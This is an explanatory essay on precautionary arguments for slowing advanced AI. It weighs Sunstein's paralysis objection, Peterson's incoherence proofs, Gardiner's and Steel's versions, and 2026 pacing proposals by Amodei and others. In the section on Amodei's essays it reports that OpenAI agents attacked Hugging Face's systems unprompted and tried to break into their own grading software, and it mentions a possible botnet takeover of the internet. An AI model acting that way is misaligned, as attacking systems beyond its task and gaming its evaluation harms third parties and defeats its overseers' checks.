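# Do the risks of not building advanced AI defeat precautionary calls to slow it down?

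## The precautionary principle, the paralysis objection and the proposals to slow AI

The precautionary principle calls for action against a threatened harm before science has established that the harm is real. It comes from environmental law, where a regulator may have to decide what to do about a chemical that seems to be killing fish when proof is ten years away. Since 2023, many people who want to slow the development of artificial intelligence have argued similarly that developers should hold back until somebody knows whether much more capable systems will be safe, because the damage could be enormous. One reply, which is older than the AI debate, is that holding back has dangers of its own, so a rule that forbids every dangerous option also forbids holding back.

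How much that reply achieves depends on the exact rule, and on how large the dangers of holding back are.

### The weak and the strong principle

The version of the precautionary principle that most governments have accepted is mild. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which a United Nations conference on environment and development adopted in 1992, covers "threats of serious or irreversible damage". In such cases, governments may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as an excuse to put off affordable action against environmental damage. A government may still decline to act because the threat is small or the remedy costs more than it is worth, but not merely because the science is uncertain.

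In January 1998 a group of scientists, lawyers and environmental activists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and wrote a stricter version of the precautionary principle. They held that when an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", people should take precautionary measures even if science has not fully established cause and effect. They added that the "burden of proof" should fall on whoever proposes the activity, not on the public. The principle in this form no longer mentions cost or requires that the harm be serious.

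Critics take this kind of wording to its limit and describe a strong precautionary principle, which requires people to stop an activity whenever it might cause serious harm, no matter what is lost by stopping. The usual example is the Wingspread statement, although its text is a little less strict than its reputation suggests. It calls for precautionary measures, which need not mean a ban, and requires anyone who applies it to examine the alternatives, including doing nothing.

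### Sunstein's objection

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, made the best-known case against the strong version in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), objecting that "it leads in no directions at all". He accepts the weak version. People buy smoke detectors without proof that the house will burn, and governments can sensibly take similar precautions.

The paralysis objection is that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including inaction, and so guides no choice. Every option carries some risk to health or the environment, and the principle requires a regulator to block whatever might cause such harm. But regulation might itself cause harm by taking away something useful, pushing people towards a substitute with its own hazards, or using up money that they would otherwise have spent on staying healthy. The principle therefore forbids the regulation too.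 It also forbids inaction, because the danger of inaction was the reason for regulating.

Sunstein's closest example to the AI debate is the approval of medicines. A government that requires very long trials protects patients from badly tested drugs, but it also produces what he calls a "drug lag", in which patients go without drugs that would have helped them. If the precautionary rule is that nobody may expose people to a possible serious harm without proof of safety, then it forbids both the company from selling the drug and the regulator from withholding it.

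Sunstein offers a psychological explanation for why so many people still find the principle helpful. He argues that it seems to give guidance only because they apply it to some of the risks and overlook the rest. In his account, people weigh losses more heavily than gains they never received, so a death from a new drug counts for more than a death the drug would have prevented. They also tend to think of nature as kind. They focus on dangers that come easily to mind and neglect others, often with little regard to probability, and they overlook the knock-on effects of regulation entirely.

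If the paralysis objection succeeds, it rules out the strong precautionary principle as a rule for making decisions, but it does not show that any particular precaution is unwise. A regulator who gives up the principle must still decide how long drug trials should last. Similarly, if a pause in AI development has serious risks, then "it might cause serious harm" cannot settle whether to pause. That leaves open whether a pause is a good idea. Several philosophers have replied that a properly stated principle escapes the objection, and Sunstein himself later defended a limited one for catastrophes.

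### Two ways in which danger depends on time

The effect of slowing AI on each danger depends on how that danger varies with time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two cases in *Superintelligence* (2014).

A state risk is danger that accumulates for as long as the world stays in a given condition. For example, if a house with faulty wiring has a 1 per cent chance of fire each year, a family living there for ten years faces a chance of just under 10 per cent of at least one fire, and moving out sooner reduces it. A step risk is danger that comes from making a transition, regardless of how long the wait before it is. A patient who postpones surgery for a month, for example, still faces the same risks from the anaesthetic and the operation, unless somebody has used the month to prepare.

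Pandemics and incurable diseases are state risks, at least if advanced AI would bring them under control, because each year without it is another year of exposure. Handing important work to a system more capable than its makers is mostly a step risk. A delay prolongs exposure to the state risks, and reduces the step risk only if people use the time to make the step safer. AI also creates some state risk, since each month that badly secured systems already in operation keep running brings another chance of an accident. Still, the distinction shows why anyone judging a proposed delay needs to know what people will do during it.

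### What people ask for when they ask for slower AI

A slowdown is any measure that makes advanced AI arrive later than it otherwise would. The usual target is the frontier, meaning the most capable systems at a given time and the work that produces stronger ones. 80,000 Hours explained in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow and people could go on using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini exactly as before. Researchers could also go on finding scientific and medical uses for them. A slowdown therefore loses only the benefits that stronger AI would have added to today's, which is a smaller loss than having no AI at all.

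The first call to reach a wide public came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not act. A pause here means a halt to some part of development that its proposers intend to be temporary. No leading laboratory stopped, and developers passed the GPT-4 ceiling long ago. The proposed six-month pause is out of date, but the letter also set out a principle that is still relevant. It held that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, which comes close to Wingspread's burden of proof.

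The same institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 went further. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human beings at essentially all intellectual work, until there is both broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably and strong public support. The ban has no end date, so it would stay in place unless those who want it lifted supply the evidence. Of the well-known calls to slow AI, this is the most exposed to the paralysis objection, because its conditions for lifting the ban do not mention what might be lost by waiting.

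At the end of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from employees of the frontier companies, brought a milder term into the debate: "pacing", meaning limits that let frontier development continue at a reduced rate. In a September podcast, ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun described the letter as the first in a series of events that moved AI safety from specialist circles into mass politics. Her fellow guest Nathan Lambert thought "pacing" a better word than "pause" but complained that nobody can measure the frontier. His complaint has some weight, because limiting a rate requires a quantity to measure, and a company accused of going too fast will dispute the measurement.

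### Amodei's two essays

The phrase reached a much larger audience through Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that two things had convinced him that companies must improve their models more slowly. The first was that AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, which he thought had made progress drastically faster since the summer. The second was an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked, and tried to break into the software that was grading them. The damage was slight, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network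 of hijacked computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars.

He says pacing means that companies take the time to make their models safe and that outsiders confirm it, not that training halts. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working within each company with roughly an employee's access, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first.

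Amodei wrote that the idea of a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because nobody could have said what to do with the time. The models of that period were too weak to deceive anyone or to act coherently in the world, and he compared studying them for safety to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment (the work of making AI systems behave as their makers intend). This is step-risk reasoning, because the value of the delay lies in the preparation. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that he wants the time for alignment, tighter day-to-day operations, better testing, and research into what goes on inside the models.

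In a sequel published on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes people can build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to think otherwise.

Two of these reasons concern what would be lost by not building advanced AI. The paralysis objection appeals to the same kind of loss, but Amodei wants a slowdown. In September he had illustrated the second reason with the death of his father, from a disease that became curable a few years later. His belief that safe AI is possible is a different kind of reason, an estimate of how dangerous it is to build, and the other reasons depend heavily on it. Possible cures are a poor reason to hurry towards a system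 that would kill the people who need them, and Amodei more or less concedes this by promising to stop if he changed his mind.

None of the three shows directly that a pause is infeasible. The case for that is in the September essay's discussion of China. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, reports that the essay sets out four levels of possible agreement with Beijing, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports that Amodei thought agreement on a global pause "unlikely", and that he wants democracies to keep as large a lead as they can because the lead gives them room to slow down. (A lead is the time by which the front-running developer or country is ahead of its closest rival.) The columnist argues that any such deal would be hard to verify, because satellites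 can count missiles, but a data centre training a new model looks from outside just like one answering questions about recipes. If that makes an international pause infeasible, it also makes an international speed limit infeasible, so it is a weak reason to prefer one to the other.

The sequel also outlined legislation on five principles: compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement through a waiting period before a new model may help build its successor, and pacing tied to capability. Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model, the long and expensive first stage of building one, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that smaller-scale research continued, that Amodei denied that a safety incident had caused the delay, and that he would extend it if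 progress on security disappointed him. It also reports that Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion. The listing gives Amodei reasons to dislike a full stop that have nothing to do with the public good, but this doesn't weaken his arguments, and a judge can test them without settling his motives.

Within days several writers told him he had not gone far enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) estimated that the delay to pre-training would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thought this figure slightly too low. He wants a pause on AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt at a deal with China. He would resume development only if the talks fail and China's leaders seem determined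 to race regardless, and then as slowly as the race allows.

Amodei and Lifland both take competition from China seriously, but they disagree about how long it takes to learn to build superintelligence safely. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would help a great deal. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years, far longer than the American lead allows, so he concludes that a slowdown in one country cannot be enough. Neither supports his estimate with a measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained with some justification that Amodei asserts that good choices can make the risks "very small" without arguing for it.

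Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, wants development stopped outright. He had compared the September proposal to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. After the follow-up, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that slowing to 85 km/h would have been a fairer comparison. UA.News reported on 3 December that, a few hours after Amodei published, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become.

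### The risks of not building, and how to judge a proposal

Critics can raise four risks against all of these proposals. Slowing down means forgone benefits, such as medical treatments that arrive later or never. A pause may create a compute overhang, in which chips and better methods accumulate unused and allow a fast jump in capabilities when the pause ends. It may also cause displacement, in which development shifts to those who do not slow down and who may be less careful. Finally, the world may stay exposed for longer to other catastrophes, such as pandemics, that advanced AI could have helped to prevent.

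These risks differ in size from one proposal to the next. A six-week delay at one company and a worldwide ban without an end date do not forgo the same cures, and they do not hand the same opening to a rival. Someone who has a particular proposal on the desk therefore needs to work through it in order:

1. Establish which version of the precautionary principle the proposal relies on, if it relies on one at all, and what exactly the critic says is wrong with it.
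2. Estimate each of the four risks for this proposal, with its actual length and scope, and set them against the danger that the slowdown would reduce.
3. Separate the losses that people could make good later from those that they could not.
4. Ask whether a narrower slowdown, which restricts only the most dangerous work or depends on a condition such as a failed safety test, would keep most of the protection at a lower cost.
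5. Decide whether the objection defeats the proposal itself or only a principle that the proposal could do without.

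## Identify which principle is used and which charge is made

A critic who answers a call to slow AI with "not building it is dangerous too" could be making any of three charges. The first is incoherence, meaning that the advocate's principle forbids both building and not building. The second is self-defeat, meaning that the slowdown would raise the risk its supporters want to lower. The third is outweighing, meaning that the slowdown would lower that risk but do more harm than good overall. People often confuse these charges, although each needs different evidence and only incoherence is a paralysis objection in the strict sense.

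### What each charge has to establish

Applied to AI, the charge of incoherence goes like this:

1. The advocate relies on a principle that forbids any course of action that might cause serious harm, whatever it costs to give that course up.
2. Building more advanced AI might cause serious harm.
3. Refraining from building it might also cause serious harm, for example by leaving people to die of diseases it would have cured.
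4. So the principle forbids both building and refraining, and nobody can use it to choose between them.

The claims about harm are nearly impossible to refute, because each requires only that harm be possible. The claim about what the advocate believes is weaker, and the evidence against it is in the advocate's own words. The charge fails if the advocate's argument for a slowdown depends on how likely the harm is, covers only one kind of harm, or takes account of costs. Even when the charge succeeds, it gives nobody a reason to build, because the principle forbids building too.

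The charge of self-defeat is about consequences:

1. The purpose of the slowdown is to make an AI catastrophe less likely.
2. The slowdown would also change who builds advanced AI, or how suddenly it arrives.
3. Those changes would add more to the chance of an AI catastrophe than the extra time would take away.
4. So the slowdown would make an AI catastrophe more likely.

Evidence that rivals slowed down too, or that researchers used the time to make systems much safer, would count against the charge of self-defeat. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Some fit this charge, such as a national security exemption that pushes the work into secretive military programmes, or a pause that comes too early and leaves people unwilling to pause when it matters. Others, such as a recession or a ban that becomes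 permanent, are costs that a slowdown could have even if it made AI safer. Bostrom calls the possibilities "many and quite plausible" but doesn't assign them probabilities, so the list is only a guide to what to investigate.

The charge of outweighing concedes that the slowdown works:

1. The slowdown would make an AI catastrophe somewhat less likely.
2. It would also cost lives, knowledge and protection against other dangers.
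3. Those losses are worse than the reduction in danger is good.
4. So people should reject the slowdown.

Better estimates of the benefits and losses could refute this charge, but they might not settle the dispute. Two people could agree on every figure and still disagree about how many deaths this decade are as bad as a 1 per cent chance of extinction. A critic can bring this charge and the charge of self-defeat against the same proposal only as alternatives, because this one assumes that the slowdown reduces the danger, while self-defeat means that it doesn't.

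A post on AI and the precautionary principle from Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, shows how easily the charges can be confused. It repeats Sunstein's charge of incoherence, but on the grounds that throttling AI would deprive society of large benefits, such as help with vaccines and with predicting how proteins fold, and that nobody can yet judge which loss would be worse. This is really the charge that the benefits lost by slowing AI outweigh the harms avoided, and the post doesn't compare the two. The examples are also weak, because systems that predict protein structures already exist and a slowdown at the frontier would not shut them down.

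### How the wording decides whether inaction counts

*Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002), by the philosopher Neil Manson, offers a useful way to check for incoherence. As *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) explains, Manson found the same three parts in every version of the principle: a damage condition, which specifies the harm; a knowledge condition, which specifies how much people must know about the link between the activity and the harm; and a remedy, which people should apply if the activity meets the first two conditions.

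Advocates can specify each part in different ways. A principle paralyses its user when the remedy meets the same damage and knowledge conditions as the activity. The table below assumes the remedy is a worldwide ban on more advanced AI.

| Damage condition | Knowledge condition | Does building AI meet both? | Does the ban meet both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any harm to human health | Bare possibility | Yes | Yes |
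| Many avoidable deaths | A credible mechanism | Yes, if the danger from AI is credible | Yes, if it is credible that AI would have prevented many deaths |
| Human extinction | Bare possibility | Yes | Yes, since a ban could conceivably end in extinction |
| Human extinction | A credible mechanism | Yes, if the danger from AI is credible | Only if there is a credible route from the ban to extinction |

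A precautionary principle limited to extinction risks still faces the objection that precautions may be catastrophic too. Manson used the name "catastrophe principle" for the version in which a bare possibility of catastrophe requires action. He compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might lead to eternal suffering. The standard reply to Pascal is that some other god might punish people who believe for that reason. Similarly, any precaution might also lead to a catastrophe, so the principle would count against the precaution as well.

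Raising the knowledge condition removes most of these far-fetched possibilities, but Turner and Hartzell point out that a precautionary principle is meant to guide people before the science is settled. If it requires too much evidence, it no longer applies to the cases it was meant for. An advocate of slowing AI has to choose a standard of evidence that the danger from AI meets and the danger from the slowdown does not.

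The choice of remedy also matters, because it is much harder to argue that compulsory testing might cause mass death than that a permanent worldwide ban might. Turner and Hartzell distinguish abstaining from an activity, making its harm less likely, reducing that harm, and repairing it afterwards. For AI, these could mean not training a model, testing it before release, restricting what it can access, and preparing to recover from an attack.

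Defenders of precaution say that Sunstein overlooked choices of this kind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the economist Alan Randall's reply that Sunstein's charge rests on the hidden assumptions that any risk triggers the principle and that the risks of acting and of not acting are typically about equal. Most versions mention only severe dangers, and in many past cases regulating was far less dangerous than leaving things alone. The philosopher Daniel Steel found that in alleged cases of excessive precaution, governments had often not regulated at all or had done something minor, such as putting a warning label on products containing saccharin.

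That history is good evidence against the assumption that the two sides always balance, but much weaker evidence about AI. A label on a sweetener has almost no downside, whereas a ban on superintelligence could mean losing large benefits if the hopes for it are even partly right.

### "If nobody builds it, everyone dies"

The best-known recent statement that not building is dangerous comes from Bostrom. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long advocated stopping AI development, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone alive now will die within decades unless something changes. Superintelligence might prevent these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He compares building it to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise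 die. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because a player who declines to play is safe.

How well this argument works against a precautionary principle depends on the principle's damage condition. If the damage is the death of people now alive, ordinary mortality meets that condition. These deaths also meet almost any knowledge condition, because nobody doubts that people will die of old age, though it is far less certain that superintelligence would save them. A principle with this damage condition could easily forbid both building superintelligence and banning it.

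But "everyone dies" can describe two different events. Without superintelligence, everyone now alive eventually dies, but children are born, and languages, families and institutions carry on. If a superintelligence kills everyone, there are no later generations. Most people who want to slow AI because it might cause extinction have the second event in mind, not ordinary mortality.

Bostrom can treat the two events as comparable because he chooses what he calls a person-affecting perspective, which considers only the interests of people who already exist. He leaves the impersonal perspective, which also counts future generations, for later work, and says existential risks become a central concern there. Even for people now alive, the two events aren't equally bad. Extinction next year would take about seventy years of life from a ten-year-old and only a few from a ninety-year-old. Bostrom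 therefore compares expected years of life rather than numbers of deaths.

A further question is whether a ban causes the deaths it fails to prevent. Wingspread's wording covers activities that raise threats of harm, but people were dying of old age long before anybody proposed a ban. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related view, that a government's duty not to harm its people is stronger than its duty to do them good, so harm from its decisions is worse than a missed benefit. But a government that bans research into a cure stops other people from attempting a rescue, which is more like blocking an ambulance than failing to call one, so this view helps the ban's advocate less than it seems to.

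Bostrom's better argument against someone who fears extinction is that a world without superintelligence still faces some existential risk, which looks set to grow as other powerful technologies appear. This is the kind of harm that person fears. If he is right, avoiding superintelligence is not a safe baseline even for someone who cares only about extinction, although he leaves the size of the risk open.

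His main argument is a charge of outweighing, since he wants people to compare the two paths and does not conclude that precaution is incoherent. His calculations often favour a short pause once very advanced systems exist. He also says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### Peterson's different kind of incoherence

The philosopher Martin Peterson uses "incoherent" in a different sense from Sunstein. In *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006), he argued that the principle, as a rule for choosing between actions, contradicts other rules that a rational person should accept. One of these objections could apply to a principle even if the other did not.

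Peterson's argument, as set out by Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, begins with a modest version that Peterson thinks every defender must accept. Suppose that two acts could each lead to a fatal outcome, meaning one whose badness passes some cut-off. If the outcomes are equally bad, and their chances are not negligible, people should prefer the act that is sufficiently less likely to end that way. Peterson then adds three conditions on rational choice:

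- Dominance: if one act turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, a rational person does not prefer the other.
- Total order: a rational person can rank all the acts, and the ranking never goes round in a circle.
- The Archimedean condition: if a good outcome becomes less likely and a merely acceptable one more likely, some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.

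He proves that nobody can satisfy all three conditions and the precautionary rule at once. Boyer-Kassem adapts a numerical example from Steel that helps to show why. One gamble offers a 25 per cent chance each of gaining 10, gaining 5, losing 5 and losing 10. A second gamble changes those chances to 15, 35, 35 and 15 per cent. This makes the best and worst outcomes less likely and leaves the average result at zero. A person who accepts the Archimedean condition may regard the two gambles as equal. But if only the loss of 10 counts as fatal, the precautionary rule favours the second gamble because it is safer, and nobody can prefer one gamble while regarding the two as equal.

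This rule recommends a ban whenever the ban makes a fatal outcome sufficiently less likely and the other conditions hold, so it does not leave its user paralysed. Peterson's objection is nearly the opposite, that under the rule no number of cures could justify more than a slight increase in the chance of catastrophe.

Boyer-Kassem accepts the proof's logic but disputes its premises. He argues that Peterson's set-up requires people to know all the possible outcomes, whereas many writers think precaution matters most when they do not. (People deciding whether to use chlorofluorocarbons, for example, did not know that the chemicals could damage the ozone layer.) He also rejects the Archimedean condition, because defenders of precaution believe that some outcomes are too bad for ordinary benefits to compensate, and the condition rules this out without argument. Lastly, he argues that Peterson's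 modest version does not capture the principle, because it compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each act.

Peterson (2017) replied in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* that he could answer each objection. Boyer-Kassem (2017) defended his objections in a rejoinder, *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, and maintained that nobody had shown the principle to be incoherent.

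The argument has since moved in Peterson's favour, at least in theory. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, proved more general versions of both of Peterson's theorems that allow for cases where people cannot say which of two events is more likely, or which of two outcomes is better. One of Stewart's examples is whether slowing AI research would help to prevent extinction or would delay great improvements in the lives of millions. Stewart also reads Boyer-Kassem's earlier rejoinder as conceding that Peterson's handling of uncertainty can be defended.

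Two hypothetical AI projects illustrate Stewart's first theorem. Both have the same chance of causing a catastrophe, but one is more likely to produce a cure for cancer. Because they are equally dangerous, the theorem's version of the principle does not allow anyone to rule out either project, while common sense favours the one with the better chance of a cure. Defenders of the principle can avoid this conflict by dropping its rule for equally dangerous options, and Stewart acknowledges that some of them might not accept that rule. His second theorem does not use the rule, so dropping it does not avoid that theorem. The second theorem also uses a considerably weaker Archimedean condition.

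These results show that an advocate who puts avoiding catastrophe above everything else has to give up some attractive ideas about trade-offs. The advocate should say which ones. The results fall well short of showing that a ban on AI is both required and forbidden.

### Gardiner's restriction

Stephen Gardiner avoided the problem in another way, by limiting when the principle applies. He began with maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. On its own, this rule can be absurdly cautious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, even if the second is 99 per cent certain to yield 15.

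Gardiner, drawing on the political philosopher John Rawls, therefore allows maximin only when four conditions hold: people have no reliable probabilities, they care relatively little about gains above the minimum it guarantees, the options it rejects have unacceptable outcomes, and the outcomes are realistic. His everyday example is buying insurance.

AI plausibly meets the condition about probabilities. Yudkowsky and Soares regard superintelligence as almost certain doom, whereas Amodei in 2023 put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent (quoted by the blogger natezsharpe in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*). Extinction is clearly unacceptable, and many researchers consider it a realistic outcome, though others dispute that.

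Gardiner's principle applies only if people care little about the potential gains, and people differ on this. Someone with a comfortable life and decades ahead might care little about what superintelligence could add, while someone dying of a disease it could cure would care a great deal. Bostrom similarly argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are secure. A government that uses Gardiner's principle to justify a long ban would have to explain whose indifference to the gains it is relying on.

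Maximin also supports a ban only if the ban's worst case is better than the worst case of building. If a ban could also realistically end in extinction, for example through an engineered pandemic, the worst cases are equally bad and maximin gives no reason to prefer either option. So Gardiner's version avoids incoherence only if the realistic dangers of a ban stop short of extinction.

### A total ban under Steel's test

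Steel offers the most practical test. He starts from a general rule that uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction when a threat is serious. Anyone who applies the rule must specify the damage, the level of knowledge and the remedy, and keep the three in proportion to each other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that proportion has two parts, consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the principle must not recommend against its own remedy. Efficiency means that people should choose the least costly of the remedies the principle can consistently recommend.

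Take a worldwide ban, with no end date, on building anything more capable than today's frontier systems.

Steel begins with a safety target and defines the damage as a failure to meet it. An advocate of a ban on advanced AI might choose "AI never causes human extinction". This makes the test too easy for the ban to pass, because a pandemic that AI could have stopped would not count against it, however many people the pandemic killed. A fairer target is that humanity survives the century, whatever the threat.

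Steel wants the least demanding knowledge condition under which the principle can be applied consistently. Bare possibility is too weak a condition, because enforcing the ban could conceivably start a nuclear war, so the principle would also count against the ban. The advocate could instead require a mechanism that experts find credible, with evidence for at least some of its parts. The danger from AI arguably meets this standard. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face unprompted, which is evidence for one part of the mechanism, that AI systems may do harmful things nobody asked for. The attack did not show that such systems could kill everyone.

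To be consistent, advocates of a ban must hold it to the same standard. A ban could lead to extinction by driving the work into a secret programme that takes fewer precautions. Advocates who find the danger credible when a company builds the system openly cannot call it speculative when a government builds the same system in secret. It is unclear whether a ban would make such a disaster more likely than leaving everyone free to build. A ban could also lead to extinction through an engineered pandemic that advanced AI would have stopped, but only if the AI would have arrived in time and helped defenders more than it helped attackers.

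If either route meets the standard, this version of the principle is inconsistent. The advocate can raise the standard again, though that might also exclude the danger from AI, or change the remedy, perhaps by adding inspections or vaccine funding to the ban.

A ban that passes still has to be efficient. If a narrower measure would also meet the target with fewer downsides, Steel's principle recommends it instead. Yudkowsky and Soares, whose proposed ban also covers computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms, evidently think that nothing much narrower would be enough. Amodei thinks that developers can build AI safely if they take enough time. If he is right, a total ban is inefficient. This is mostly a disagreement about facts, which Steel's test cannot resolve.

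A ban that nobody could evade might well meet both the consistency and efficiency requirements, while one that drove development into secret programmes could easily fail on consistency. But even a ban that meets both might not be worth having. The efficiency requirement compares it only with less burdensome ways of reaching the same target and sets no limit on the burden itself, so people have to consider that burden when they choose the target. If they chose "nobody dies of a disease that advanced AI could have cured", the ban would fail, provided such cures are credible. Defenders of a ban can therefore use Steel's test to answer the charge of incoherence, but not the charge that the risks of not building advanced AI outweigh the risks of building it.

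### Who relies on a strong principle

Few prominent advocates of slowing AI need a precautionary principle. Yudkowsky and Soares argue from the probability of disaster. If superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, then building it would be a mistake under nearly any sensible decision rule, including a comparison of expected gains and losses. A critic has to dispute their probability, because the charge that the precautionary principle is incoherent does not apply to this argument. Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay, which would be odd if they thought that any possible catastrophe was reason enough not to build it.

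He also describes a second group, who say that even a one-in-ten chance of annihilation would justify an indefinite moratorium. If they mean that no benefit could justify such a gamble, their argument comes close to a strong principle and is open to Peterson's questions about trade-offs. But they may instead oppose the gamble because a one-in-ten chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 800 million lives, in which case they are weighing consequences.

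Amodei and Lifland both argue from consequences. They disagree about how much safety would improve with extra time, and that disagreement would make no sense if a possible harm were enough to decide the question.

natezsharpe argues against building artificial general intelligence (AI that matches the smartest people in essentially every field) until people are far more confident that it is safe. That sounds like Wingspread's burden of proof, but the stated reason is that the "risk-benefit calculus" does not justify the gamble. The post recommends continuing with less general AI tools, partly for the sake of curing diseases, and considers a pause on all frontier development neither feasible nor quite warranted yet. An advocate who makes these distinctions is already counting the cost of precaution.

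The Future of Life Institute comes closest to a strong precautionary principle, because the conditions in its 2023 letter and 2025 statement leave out the downsides of waiting. But someone could sign the statement after concluding that the danger is large and the downsides of waiting are comparatively small, and the charge of incoherence would not apply to that person.

A critic can tell which kind of argument an advocate of slowing AI is making by asking how large the benefits, or how small the danger, would have to be before the advocate would let development go ahead. An advocate who relies on a strong precautionary principle cannot name any benefit that would be enough, but one who is weighing consequences should be able to give at least a rough answer, and the critic can then argue about the figures.

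## Estimate the medical and scientific benefits a slowdown would forgo

The 170,000 daily deaths that Bostrom hopes superintelligence could mostly prevent come to 62 million a year. Nobody can charge a slowdown with all of them. At most it costs the lives that stronger systems would have saved, and only for as long as it holds those systems' medical results back. A rough estimate therefore multiplies four numbers:

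deaths from a slowdown = deaths per day × share that advanced AI could prevent × share of that benefit that needs systems stronger than today's × days by which the slowdown postpones the benefit

Multiplying the daily deaths averted by the length of the delay works even if cures arrive gradually. Suppose medicine improved over twenty years until 50,000 fewer people died each day. A one-year delay would push the whole improvement back by a year. It would cause few extra deaths at first and more later, but the total would eventually reach a full year of 50,000 a day, or about 18 million. The estimate assumes that the AI does what its makers intend, and weighing these deaths against the chance that it doesn't is a separate step.

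A prevented death here means one that comes later than it otherwise would, so the benefit depends heavily on how much later. Bostrom assumes that the average person alive today has 40 years left. A healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country has roughly a 0.07 per cent chance of dying in a given year. If medicine could keep everyone at that level of risk, people would live for another 1,400 years on average (1 divided by 0.0007). In another case he considers, ageing remains untreated and the average rises only from 40 years to 60. A count of prevented deaths doesn't capture this difference between treating ageing and improving treatments for particular diseases.

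### Amodei's forecast and what has happened since

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, predicted in 2024 that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He claims that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, accounts for more than half of progress in biology. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and many of the discoveries could have come earlier. For example, biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei infers that talent is scarce, and that millions of copies of a very capable AI could make such discoveries at ten times the present rate. He doubts that the rate could rise a hundredfold, because cells take time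 to grow and many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.

Amodei expects advanced AI to reliably prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, cut cancer cases and deaths by 95 per cent or more, prevent Alzheimer's, and double the human lifespan to about 150. If most of that came true, advanced AI could prevent perhaps 80 per cent of today's deaths. Amodei says he did not use a rigorous method to compile the list. His argument that talent drives discovery is also weaker than it looks, because the history of great discoveries leaves out equally clever people who worked on other problems for decades and found nothing.

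Nobody can say yet whether the forecast was right, because the 5 to 10 years begin only when "powerful AI" exists. Amodei defines this as a system that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields, works alone on tasks lasting days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies. In 2024 he thought it could arrive as early as 2026. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he still placed it perhaps one or two years away, and possibly much further.

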